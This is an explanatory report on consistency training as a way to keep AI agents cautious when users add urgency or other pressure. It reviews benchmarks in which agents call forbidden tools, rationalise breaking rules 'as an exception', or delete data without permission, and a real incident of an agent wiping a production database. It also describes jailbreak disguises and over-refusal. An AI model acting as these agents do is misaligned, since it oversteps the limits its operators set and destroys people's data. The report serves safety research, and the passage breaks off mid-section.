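# Consistency training to keep AI agents cautious under pressure

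## Caution, pressure and the idea of training for sameness

Consistency training trains a language model to behave the same way on two versions of a request when the second adds something that should make no difference. Researchers developed it for chat models, mainly to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe) and jailbreaks (framings, such as role-play, that get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse). It could also apply to AI agents, which are language models that act on computers as well as answer questions. An agent that normally checks before an irreversible step may skip the check when the user mentions that time is short, and a developer could train it to act as it would without the time pressure. Most of the evidence so far comes from single replies, while agents work over many steps.

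### One request in three versions

In an invented example that this report will return to, an engineer gives an agent access to a company's database server and asks it to free 200 gigabytes of disk space. The agent lists the folders and finds a large archive of old orders that nothing has touched for eight months.

In the neutral version, the engineer adds nothing to the request, and the agent looks for a backup of the archive, finds none that it can confirm, and asks whether it may delete the folder. In the pressured version, the server and the request are the same, but the engineer adds that a client demo starts in ten minutes, and the agent deletes the folder at once. In the third version, the engineer attaches the log of a backup from the night before, including a successful test restore, and writes that the agent may delete the archive. The agent is right to delete it in this version,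 and does so.

The agent takes the same action in the second and third versions, but the added text makes deletion safer in only one of them. A demo in ten minutes makes waiting more harmful, but it neither creates a backup nor grants permission. The log and the approval remove both reasons to stop.

*Caution* means checking, asking or declining before a step that is irreversible or has high stakes. A *cue* is text in the context that can change a model's behaviour without being a valid reason to change it. A *pressure cue* is one that pushes towards finishing the task: urgency, a threat, a demand from a superior or repeated failure. The *clean prompt* is the request without the cue, and the *cued prompt*, which many papers call the "wrapped" prompt, is the request with it. When the request is a risky agent task and the cue is pressure, this report calls them the *neutral version* and the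 *pressured version*. The third version is neither neutral nor pressured, because a backup log is a valid reason to change behaviour. An agent that ignores the demo but still responds to the log has *selectivity*. An agent that kept refusing even when given the log would show *over-refusal*, which means declining a harmless request because it looks risky.

It is sometimes harder to tell mere pressure from a real reason to hurry. If the engineer had written that the disk would be full in ten minutes and the database would then start losing orders, the agent would have had a real reason to act quickly. But that would be more a reason to do something reversible, such as moving the archive to another disk, than to delete the archive without checking it.

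The slip in the pressured version is invented, but it follows a real pattern. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) found in *PropensityBench* that models chose forbidden tools more often under pressure than without it.

### What an agent is, and how training changes one

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking a token, appending it and repeating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems in which such a model has access to tools, such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface, and uses them to pursue goals with much less human oversight. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a *tool call* is a stretch of the model's output in a fixed format, such as JSON, that invokes an external function. The surrounding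 software runs the function and pastes the result back into the model's context. The deletion in the example is only a line of text until that software executes it. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of reasoning, tool calls and tool results in one run.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with target responses and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make those responses more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own responses, a scoring rule grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models when and how to call tools, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). *On-policy* training uses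 responses that the current model produces during training.

For each token of input, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its result to it, and after the last layer the model converts the list into next-token probabilities (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). A *residual-stream activation* is the state of the list at one token after one layer. Since the output depends on these numbers, a developer can train on them directly instead of on the output text.

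### The objective and what it leaves open

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general aim of consistency training as one formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[\,d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two versions of it. The function $f_\theta$ is whatever the trainer records about a model with parameters $\theta$, $d$ measures distance, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests and pairs of versions. Training changes $\theta$ to make that average small. In the database example, $\tau_1$ adds nothing and $\tau_2$ adds the demo. If $f_\theta$ records 1 when the agent deletes without checking and 0 when it does not, and $d$ is the absolute difference, the formula gives the share of pairs in which the agent acts differently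 under pressure.

To use the formula, a trainer first has to choose which versions to pair. The agent learns to disregard whatever differs between the two. Pairs that vary only the deadline may teach it nothing about threats, and mistakenly pairing the neutral version with the one containing the backup log would teach it to ignore approval.

Consistency training can compare final actions, the exact wording of replies, activations, or whole trajectories, and this choice largely determines which distance measure makes sense. The usual measure for wording is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives high probability to the target text. For activations, it is the squared difference between two lists of numbers. A count of unsafe actions is closest to what the developer cares about, but it is hard to train on because a count of zeros and ones doesn't show which small change in the parameters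 would help. Reinforcement learning is one way around this problem.

The last part, and the most consequential for safety, is the *anchor*, the side of the pair that the trainer holds fixed so that the other side moves towards it. With an ordinary symmetric distance, an agent that asks first in the neutral version and deletes in the pressured one can reach zero loss by learning either to ask in both or to delete in both. To get caution, the trainer records the model's behaviour on the neutral version, treats it as a constant target and computes updates only through the pressured side. The target stays fixed, but both versions run through the same parameters, so training on pressured prompts can still change what the agent does on neutral ones.

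### From paraphrased reviews to user opinions

The idea is older than chat models. It comes from semi-supervised learning, where a developer has few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Early methods added random noise to an unlabelled input, or to the network's internal states, and penalised the model if its prediction changed. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, replaced the noise with realistic edits. For text they used back-translation: translate a film review into French and back, and the result is a paraphrase. Their full objective has two parts:

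$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[-\log p_\theta(f^*(x_1)\mid x_1)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x_2,\hat{x}}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(p_{\tilde\theta}(y\mid x_2)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid \hat{x})\big)\big]$$

The first part is ordinary training on labelled examples $x_1$, with $f^*(x_1)$ as the correct label. The second penalises the cross-entropy (CE) between the model's predictions $y$ on an unlabelled example $x_2$ and on an edited copy $\hat{x}$, with $\lambda$ setting the weight. The tilde in $p_{\tilde\theta}$ marks a copy of the current parameters that is held fixed during each update, so training moves the prediction on the edited text towards the prediction on the original. With 20 labelled reviews from the film site IMDb, the method reached an error rate of 4.20%, lower than that of the best earlier model, which had trained on 25,000.

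Xie and colleagues require an edited example to have the same correct label as the original. A paraphrase of a positive film review, for example, is still positive. For the database agent, this condition separates a pressure cue from a valid reason. The right action is the same with and without the demo, so those two versions form a legitimate pair. Versions with and without the backup log and the approval do not, because these change the right action. The condition was easy to guarantee for film reviews but requires judgement for agent tasks, as the disk that fills in ten minutes suggests.

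In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) used pairs in which the cue was a user's opinion. They asked Google's Flan-PaLM models whether they agreed with absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Without an opinion in the prompt, all but the smallest model disagreed nearly every time. When the prompt introduced a mathematics professor who believed the sum, the models tended to agree. The team then built true and false claims from 17 public datasets, added to each a user opinion that didn't depend on whether the claim was true, and fine-tuned the models on the correct answers. The larger models then rejected the false sums almost every time, even when the user believed them, though the training data contained no arithmetic. After the same training, the smallest model agreed with every false sum.

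Before training, the team tested each model on the claims without the user's opinions and removed the ones it got wrong from its training data. They reasoned that a model that does not know whether a claim is true cannot learn that the user's opinion is irrelevant to its truth, and may learn to answer at random. The 62-billion-parameter model was close to perfect on the sums with the full filter but behaved erratically without it.

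Wei and colleagues still relied on correct labels from datasets. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) does without these labels. Its method, BCT, fine-tunes a model on cued prompts, using the model's own answers to the clean prompts as targets. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) added activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model to match its internal activations on the cued prompt to those on the clean one.

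Dropping the labels makes these methods easier to apply, but it also removes a safeguard. Xie and colleagues' objective had one term that trained the model towards correct answers and another that trained it to agree with itself. BCT and ACT have no term for correctness, so the quality of the result depends on the quality of the anchor.

### A small gap and a low rate of unsafe actions

In a forum post about their work, Irpan and colleagues suggest that alignment may sometimes be less about saying exactly the right thing than about "saying the same thing across situations". Africa and Mani note that consistent behavior is not necessarily correct, a qualification that matters for an agent with access to a production server.

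The *caution gap* is the natural measure of the harm that pressure does. It is the rate of unsafe actions in pressured versions of situations minus the rate in neutral versions of the same situations. It is modelled on Chua and colleagues' measure of bias, which is how much more often a model picks a particular wrong answer when the prompt nudges it towards that answer. Three invented agents show why the gap is not enough on its own.

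| Agent | Unsafe, neutral | Unsafe, pressured | Caution gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 32% | 30 points |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| C | 2% | 8% | 6 points |

B has no gap, the ideal result on that measure, but it is reckless, since it takes an unsafe action in 30% of risky situations with or without pressure. An agent's overall rate of unsafe actions is its neutral rate plus $s$ times the gap, where $s$ is the share of risky situations that involve pressure. When $s$ is 10%, the overall rate is 5% for A, 30% for B and 2.6% for C. B therefore takes six times as many unsafe actions as A, even though A has the widest gap. A becomes the worse of the two only if more than 93% of risky situations involve pressure.

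By the same calculation, A's overall rate would fall from 5% to 2% if consistency training closed A's gap completely and left the neutral behaviour unchanged. Getting below 2% would require a method that improves the neutral behaviour itself.

An agent can behave inconsistently even when the gap is zero. Suppose it acts unsafely in the neutral versions of 30 out of 100 situations, and in the pressured versions of 30 different ones. Both rates are 30%, so the gap is zero, but the agent behaves differently in 60 of the 100 pairs. The training objective compares the two versions of each situation, while the gap compares only the average rates. An evaluation should therefore report the gap, the number of pairs in which behavior differs, and the two rates.

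Agents can act recklessly even when nobody is hurrying them. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), which relies on a post by the founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing routine infrastructure work when it met a mismatch in login credentials and deleted a storage volume without asking. Neither that article nor Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* mentions a deadline or a threat. Crane put more of the blame on the hosting provider, whose interface let a single call erase a volume and its backups with no confirmation. One incident doesn't show how often this happens. But if an agent behaves this way in the neutral version of a scenario, using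 that version as the anchor will train it to behave the same way under pressure.

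## How much pressure weakens agents' caution

Estimates of how much pressure weakens agents' caution vary widely. In PropensityBench, the broadest test so far, Sehwag and colleagues ran 12 models through 979 scenarios, each under six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks. On average, models used a forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end. Later experiments on newer models mostly find smaller effects, and none for a few models. The estimates differ partly because the experimenters changed other things besides the pressure.

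### An approved tool that never works

Each PropensityBench scenario gives the agent a role, a task and two tools that are both supposed to complete it. One tool is approved, and the agent's standing instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would do. One forbidden tool, for example, forces an escalation of privileges to reach log files. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which means an agent copying itself, gathering resources or extending its influence. All the tools are stand-ins that do nothing outside the simulation.

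Every call to the approved tool returns an error, and the agent learns that the backend is at fault, not its own call. Only the forbidden tool can finish the task, so the safe course is to keep trying the approved tool or give up.

After an opening stage without pressure, the agent receives up to 12 messages of rising intensity. Time messages set deadlines ranging from more than six months away to less than an hour away. The senders range from automated notifications to board members. The other categories are financial loss, scarce resources, threats to the agent itself, offers of power, and hints that nobody is checking. The agent has up to 12 turns at each stage and keeps the whole history in its context. The run ends when the agent calls the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

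In the table below, the first two columns of figures show how often each model had called the forbidden tool by the end of the opening stage and by the end of the run. The third shows how often it had done so by the end of the run when the same tool had a harmless-sounding name. The last shows the average pressure level at which the model first called the tool under its original name, counting the opening stage as level 0 and excluding runs in which the model never called it.

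| Model | No pressure | Full run | Full run, harmless name | Level at which it gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% | 1.8 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% | 4.5 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% | 2.5 |
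| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% | 1.1 |

A model that rarely uses a forbidden tool can still do so under little pressure. Claude Sonnet 4 used the tool in about one in eight scenarios, usually after little pressure. GPT-4o used it almost four times as often but held out much longer first. Averaged over the models, 35% of the failures came before any pressure, and another 23% came after the first and mildest message.

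The full run gives the agent many more chances to fail than the opening stage does, so the difference between the first two columns doesn't cleanly measure the caution gap. The opening stage lasts at most 12 turns and the full run up to 156. An agent that ignored the messages and had a 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool at each of the 13 stages would use it at least once in $1 - 0.953^{13}$ of its runs, or about 46%. GPT-4o's rates are 4.7% in the opening stage and 46.1% in the full run, so the extra chances alone could account for its total.

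It can't explain everything, because the same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39%, half the rate the model reached. Gemini's first pressure message also triggered about seven times as many failures as the whole opening stage. GPT-4o made more than 90% of its forbidden calls right after a pressure message, without trying the approved tool again. But a fair baseline would also run for all 13 stages, with neutral reminders in place of the pressure.

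The content of the messages also made little difference. Average rates ranged from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for financial loss, with time pressure at 46.4%. All six categories share the broken tool and the repeated push to carry on, which may account for much of the effect.

The models knew the rule: when asked whether they could use the forbidden tool, they said no in more than 99% of scenarios. But whether they used it depended heavily on its name. When Sehwag and colleagues renamed "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode", and made similar changes elsewhere, the share of scenarios in which o4-mini used the forbidden tool rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tools' functions and the warnings stayed the same. Of those failures, 56% came in the opening stage, before any pressure was applied. That amounts to about a third of all scenarios,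 which would make o4-mini's behaviour without pressure a poor target for consistency training when tools have harmless-sounding names.

### When the safe route runs out

A broken tool can push an agent towards a forbidden one even if nobody mentions a deadline. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) calls this *agentic pressure*, the tension that builds inside a task as the permitted ways of finishing it run out. A long run uses up the agent's steps, tools fail and force retries, and the agent may reach a deadlock, where no permitted plan achieves the goal. *Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) reports the same experiment, with an identical results table and the same worked example, so the two papers count as one measurement.

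In a preliminary test, Jiang and Tang used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips under constraints. In one variant they lengthened runs from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50, and in another they made the tools unreliable. Compliance with the constraints fell in both variants, though no message had urged the agent on. It fell further for the user's explicit requirements, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones. The drop may not be due to pressure, since an agent can lose track of a budget over 50 steps. Jiang and Tang attribute their smallest model's failures mainly to forgetting.

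Their main experiment used 1,000 tasks adapted from three benchmarks (TravelPlanner, ToolBench and WebArena) and a set of medical scenarios. They added strict rules, chose goals that conflicted with those rules, and ran the tasks under low and high pressure. Compliance is the share of applicable rules that the agent satisfied at each step, averaged over the run. Goal success counts runs that reached the goal, even by breaking a rule, and justified refusals of impossible tasks.

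| Model | Compliance, low → high pressure | Goal success, low → high pressure | Rationalisation (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 → 0.322 | 0.131 → 0.092 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 → 0.328 | 0.122 → 0.116 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 → 0.397 | 0.481 → 0.500 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 → 0.468 | 0.663 → 0.585 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 → 0.545 | 0.609 → 0.690 | 4.6 |

Compliance fell for every model. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically trade safety for success, but the table supports this only for GPT-4o and, weakly, for Llama. The other three models reached fewer goals.

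In the worked example, an agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning, and a rule forbids flying. The agent finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late and checks the alternatives. It then breaks the rule, reasoning that the strict policy leads to failure and that the urgency justifies a flight "as an exception". When the request carries no urgency, the agent reaches the same dead end but declines, so the difference comes from the wording. Jiang and Tang acknowledge that their high-pressure condition relies on text such as urgency cues. Their main figures therefore mostly measure how urgent wording affects an agent that is already stuck.

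The last column of the table shows how far the agent argued itself into the violation. GPT-4o read each agent's reasoning and scored it from 0, for a refusal on principle, to 5, for an argument that the goal justifies breaking the rule. Plain confusion scored 2. On 300 runs, this judge agreed with the majority of three human raters 92.3% of the time, so the scores seem sound. The conclusion that better reasoning makes agents more vulnerable is less certain, because it rests on five models and one of them, Llama-3-70B, had the third-highest score but by far the smallest fall in compliance.

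Asking the agent to check itself didn't help. When GPT-4o had to criticise its own plan for violations before acting, its compliance under high pressure was 0.529, slightly below the 0.545 without the check, and its rationalisation score rose to 4.8. These differences are small and the table gives no error margins, but they give no reason to rely on self-criticism, which can also make the agent better at justifying violations.

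Jiang and colleagues add a formal model of why a stuck agent gives way:

$$\mathcal{P}_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{W_t}{r_t}\cdot M_t\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_t(a) = \mathcal{P}_t\,\hat{P}_{\text{fail}}(a) + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[a \text{ breaks a rule}]$$

Pressure $\mathcal{P}_t$ at step $t$ depends on the work still to do, $W_t$, divided by the remaining budget of time or steps, $r_t$, and multiplied by the user's urgency, $M_t$. The function $\sigma$ describes how sensitive the particular model is. The agent picks the action $a$ with the lowest loss $\mathcal{L}_t$, which is the expected cost of failing the task plus a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for breaking a rule. If refusing is certain to fail and breaking the rule is certain to succeed, the loss is $\mathcal{P}_t$ for refusing and $\lambda$ for breaking the rule, so the agent breaks the rule once pressure exceeds the penalty. Because urgency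 multiplies the ratio of work to budget, the same urgent sentence should weaken caution more late in a failing run than at the start of an easy one. However, the formula is a conceptual sketch that Jiang and colleagues did not fit to data.

Their proposed remedy, *pressure isolation*, changes the agent's input without changing its parameters. One model call condenses the user's messages and the raw error logs into a plain statement of the goal and the current state. A second call plans from that summary alone. Under high pressure, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance from 0.468 to 0.558, but GPT-4o's only from 0.545 to 0.561. For Qwen3-32B, the fall in compliance from low to high pressure shrank from 0.130 to 0.047, but mostly because compliance under low pressure dropped from 0.458 to 0.401. The method also depends on the first call correctly separating pressure from information. In the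 database example, it would have to remove the demo and keep the backup log.

### The same question on newer models

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including gpt-5.6-luna and deepseek-v4-flash, with a design that better separates causes. They varied three things independently: whether the instructions added urgency, such as an imminent release; whether the agent's context kept the operator's limits or replaced the history with a summary that omitted them, as can happen when software compresses a long run to save space; and whether an unauthorised action was available. A permitted route to the goal always worked, unlike in PropensityBench.

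Over all 1,200 runs, urgency raised the rate of unauthorised actions from 14.5% to 17.7%. Those rates include the half of the runs in which no such action was possible. Where one was possible and the limits had dropped out of the context, urgency raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, a difference that is barely significant by a conventional test. The rate rose from 36.7% to 63.3% for gpt-5.6-luna but fell from 86.7% to 80.0% for minimax-m2.7. These single-model figures are rough because there were only 30 runs per condition. Urgency made almost no difference where the limits stayed visible. The totals that Ying and colleagues report imply unauthorised actions in 13 of 150 runs without urgency and 15 of 150 with it.

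A follow-up by Ying and colleagues in ten other domains found the same effect more clearly. Agents took an unauthorised action in 62% of 250 runs when the situation was urgent, the action was available and the limits were missing. When the limits were restored and the urgency stayed, no agent did. Shortening the context was harmless as long as the summary kept the limits.

PropensityBench also stated its rule plainly, and its models broke it far more often. The newer models, the working safe route and the use of pressure only once could each explain the difference. The runs with missing limits are in one respect closer to the database example, because the engineer there never told the agent not to delete anything. The unauthorised actions in these tests included purging a recovery snapshot and deleting a user's messages. A cautious agent would ask before taking steps like these even if it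 saw no rule against them.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) compares eight models in simulated economies. Five of them broke safety rules more often when another character pressed them to. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate, for example, rose from 13.8% to 26.9%. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5 showed no such increase. GPT-5.4 broke rules in 11.4% of cases without pressure and 9.4% with it, so consistency training would have no increase to remove. In one setting with a position limit (a cap on the size of a holding), two models broke the limit in more than 90% of cases when nobody suggested it, but none of the eight did so when the user asked. This may be because an explicit request draws the model's attention to the rule.

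Pressure can also stop agents from doing what they are allowed to do. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), pressure text that left the agent's permissions unchanged raised the rate of unauthorised actions in finance tasks from 18.0% to 23.9%. The rate at which agents carried out authorised actions fell by more, between 16 and 26 points in each of three domains. A benchmark that counts only unsafe actions would miss this drop. The text combined urgency and high stakes with an instruction to take an alternative action, so the effects can't be attributed to urgency alone.

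### Written and accumulated pressure

Most of these experiments mix two kinds of pressure that matter differently for training. *Written pressure* is text that someone adds to the context, such as a mention of a demo in ten minutes or a memo from the board. *Accumulated pressure* comes from the run itself, including failed calls, used-up steps, alternatives that are no longer available, and the agent's reasoning about them.

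Suppose nobody tells the database agent about a demo. It tries to move the archive to another disk, but there is no room. It tries to compress the archive, but the job times out twice. It asks the engineer a question and gets no answer. After 40 steps, deletion is the only action left that would free the space.

Consistency training usually gets its pairs by deleting a sentence that expresses pressure, which leaves a neutral version. Accumulated pressure is harder to remove because it is not contained in any one sentence. Deleting the error messages would also delete the true information that the other routes are closed, so the agent would face a different problem. A neutral counterpart would need a different history. Experiments on repeated rejection, a simple form of accumulated pressure, raise the same difficulty.

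Ying and colleagues varied only written pressure. Jiang and Tang's long TravelPlanner runs had only pressure that accumulated during the task, while their main experiment combined urgent wording with a deadlock. In PropensityBench, both kinds of pressure increase together because each new message arrives after more failed calls, so we can't tell from its scores how much of the effect would remain if a developer removed the messages.

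*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of a pressure sentence from that of the conversation history, by giving a model the same sentence once in a fresh chat and once as a follow-up in a running one. If the sentence has a stronger effect in the running chat, part of that effect comes from the history. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) uses a design closer to office life, in which a manager sends up to six increasingly dissatisfied messages during a run. None of them grants permission or lifts a constraint, and neither does the fixed reply the agent gets if it asks for clarification, so the messages add pressure without giving the agent a valid reason to be less cautious.

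### What simulated emergencies leave open

A model may recognise a PropensityBench scenario as a test from clues such as a tool that fails every time, a forbidden alternative that the instructions describe at length, and a dozen messages that escalate on schedule. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it would in real use, or it might use the forbidden tool because nothing real is at stake. The messages in PropensityBench's "evaluation awareness" category tell the agent that oversight is weak and that nobody is likely to catch a risky action, so despite its name, the category does not measure whether the model believes the situation is real.

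Jiang and Tang suggest that their results are a lower bound on the risk in real deployments, where the stakes are higher. But their experiment had no real consequences, and real consequences could make agents more careful rather than more reckless.

The benchmarks also don't measure how often agents face this kind of pressure in their actual work. They use situations chosen to combine pressure with a dangerous option, and in PropensityBench the safe option never succeeds. These rates therefore describe hard cases, not how often an agent acts unsafely overall.

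## Building the pairs, and why the clean answer has to be good

Benchmarks such as PropensityBench collect situations in which agents act unsafely. Consistency training needs a narrower set, in which the agent acts safely until someone adds pressure. If the agent is already unsafe in the neutral version, the trainer has no good behavior to copy, and if it stays safe under pressure, there is little to correct.

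Irpan and colleagues built their jailbreak data on this principle. They took harmful instructions from HarmBench, a public set of requests that a model should refuse, and disguised each one in several ways. They asked the model to play a role, put adversarial text before or after the request, or hid it in a long list of harmless ones. They then generated the model's responses to both versions and kept only the cases in which it refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the model already refused.

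A developer could build pairs for an agent the same way, replacing the harmful instructions with risky tasks and the jailbreaks with pressure cues.

### Situations and cues

A suitable situation lets the agent take an irreversible or high-stakes step, and people should be able to agree on the right action before any model runs. For the database example, the developer would set up a sandboxed copy of the server with the old archive on it and no backup. The set would also need quite different tasks, such as emailing every customer or overwriting a colleague's work. Otherwise, the agent may learn to be careful only with archives. Developers can draw on published benchmarks for these situations, as Jiang and Tang did.

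The next step is to write the cues, each of which must leave the right action unchanged. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026), for example, gives a model the same research task five times, once plain and once with each of four cues: an automated productivity notice, an email from a senior co-author, an urgent review flag and a personal appeal from the principal investigator. The dataset and experimental record stay the same, so the cues give the model no new evidence.

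For the database agent, small differences in wording decide whether an added sentence is a cue or a reason:

| Sentence added to the request | Right action | Same as in the neutral version? |
|---|---|---|
| "A client demo starts in ten minutes." | Ask before deleting | Yes |
| "My manager is furious that this isn't done yet." | Ask before deleting | Yes |
| "I'm sure there's a backup somewhere." | Ask before deleting, if an unverified claim isn't enough | Depends on the developer's policy |
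| "The disk fills up in ten minutes, and then we lose orders." | Move the archive to another disk now | No |
| "My manager owns this data and says you can delete it." | Delete | No |

The second and last sentences both mention a manager, but only the last grants permission. A language model that writes hundreds of cues could easily mix up the two kinds. A sensible check is to have someone decide the right action for each version separately, and to drop the pair if the answers differ.

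The pressure in existing benchmarks doesn't always pass this check. In PropensityBench, Sehwag and colleagues describe each ingredient of a pressure message on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 10. Besides the time allowed, the ingredients include the rising cost of essential tools, the declining reliability of the data and limits on communication with other agents. These changes don't make the forbidden tool acceptable in PropensityBench. But in the database example, unreliable backup records or an engineer who can't be reached would change what a careful agent does next, so a developer can't treat such messages as mere cues.

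A pressured prompt is also longer than a neutral one, and any extra sentence might change what a model does. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) controls for this with a filler line. Before asking for a final answer, the user either applies pressure or remarks, "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening". If the database agent also deletes the archive after a remark like that, urgency did not cause the deletion.

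Several pairs can share one situation. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) takes multiple-choice questions and adds statements that the user prefers a wrong answer. One of its training sets has 12,266 pairs built on 4,288 questions, or nearly three per question. Reuse saves even more work when training agents, because a simulated server is far harder to build than a quiz question. But ten cues on one server still teach the agent about only that server, and the final test should use situations that never appeared in training.

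### Recording and filtering the runs

The developer now runs the agent on each neutral version and records what it does. This recording becomes the target, so it has to be good as well as harmless. An agent that crashes, searches the wrong disk or refuses the whole job also leaves the archive intact, but nobody would want it to behave that way under pressure. In a good target, the agent finds the archive, looks for a backup and asks the engineer a question she can answer.

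*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reproduces a researcher's plan for keeping a small model honest under pressure, which includes this kind of quality check. The plan rejects target answers that merely refuse or that open with hedging. It also tests whether the model holds the belief it is supposed to defend. Each question is asked in two or three neutral phrasings to collect about five answers, and is kept only if nearly all of them agree and are correct. The researcher wrote the plan before any training, so it includes no results.

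The equivalent for an agent is to run each neutral version several times. Five safe runs are weak evidence, because an agent that deletes without checking in 10% of runs still has a 59% chance of five safe runs in a row ($0.9^5$). It takes 29 runs to bring the chance of seeing only safe runs below 5%. The underlying rate matters more for methods that use the agent's average behaviour as the target than for training that copies one recorded run, where only that run needs to be safe.

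The developer then runs the pressured versions and keeps the situations in which the agent gives way. In the plan that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the developer uses the bad responses only to find these situations and never trains on them. In the database example, the developer keeps the case because the agent deleted the archive, then pairs the request that mentions the demo with the recording of the agent asking about the backup.

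Each of these decisions depends on a judge. Irpan and colleagues used a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash in their jailbreak experiments. When they checked it by hand on responses chosen to be difficult, they agreed with 91% of its verdicts on whether a response was unsafe. With an agent, the log records whether it deleted the archive, but someone still has to decide whether it checked well enough first.

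Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that even without labelled answers, people still choose the situations, the cues and the filter. Those choices determine which behaviour the training spreads.

### An agent that is careless 10% of the time

Suppose a developer runs an agent through neutral and pressured versions of 1,000 situations. The agent acts unsafely in 100 of the neutral versions and 400 of the pressured ones, including those for the same 100 situations. Without a filter, the developer trains on all 1,000 pairs, and the target in 100 of them is an unsafe run. Even if training works perfectly, the rate of unsafe actions under pressure falls only from 40% to the neutral rate of 10%.

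The jailbreak filter keeps 300 pairs. It drops the 600 situations in which the agent is safe either way and the 100 in which it is unsafe either way. If training corrects the 300 and changes nothing else, the rate under pressure is again 10%, but the developer no longer trains the agent to repeat its 100 careless runs. The agent may also extend the caution it learns from the 300 to the other 100, though the method doesn't guarantee this.

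The filter can do more if the agent's carelessness is random. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of acting unsafely in every neutral version, instead of always failing in the same 100. The developer can then rerun each situation until the agent acts safely, so every target will be safe. An agent that learned these targets perfectly would be safer than the original agent was even without pressure, because it would copy the original's best neutral behaviour instead of its average behaviour.

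Some methods match the model's average behaviour on the clean prompt. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) runs a model several times on the clean and cued prompts, measures how often a chosen behaviour occurs on each, and trains the model to bring the cued rate closer to the clean rate. The target for this agent would be 10%, so even if training fully succeeded, the agent would still act unsafely one time in ten.

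Real agents can be much worse than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, failed more than a third of the PropensityBench scenarios before any pressure was applied. A filter would discard all of those scenarios, even though the model most needs correcting there.

### Training models that already misbehave

Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training models to misbehave and then applying seven consistency methods to them. They planned 108 such models. They trained five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on each of four kinds of misbehaviour in five separate runs, and two models with 70 billion parameters on each kind once.

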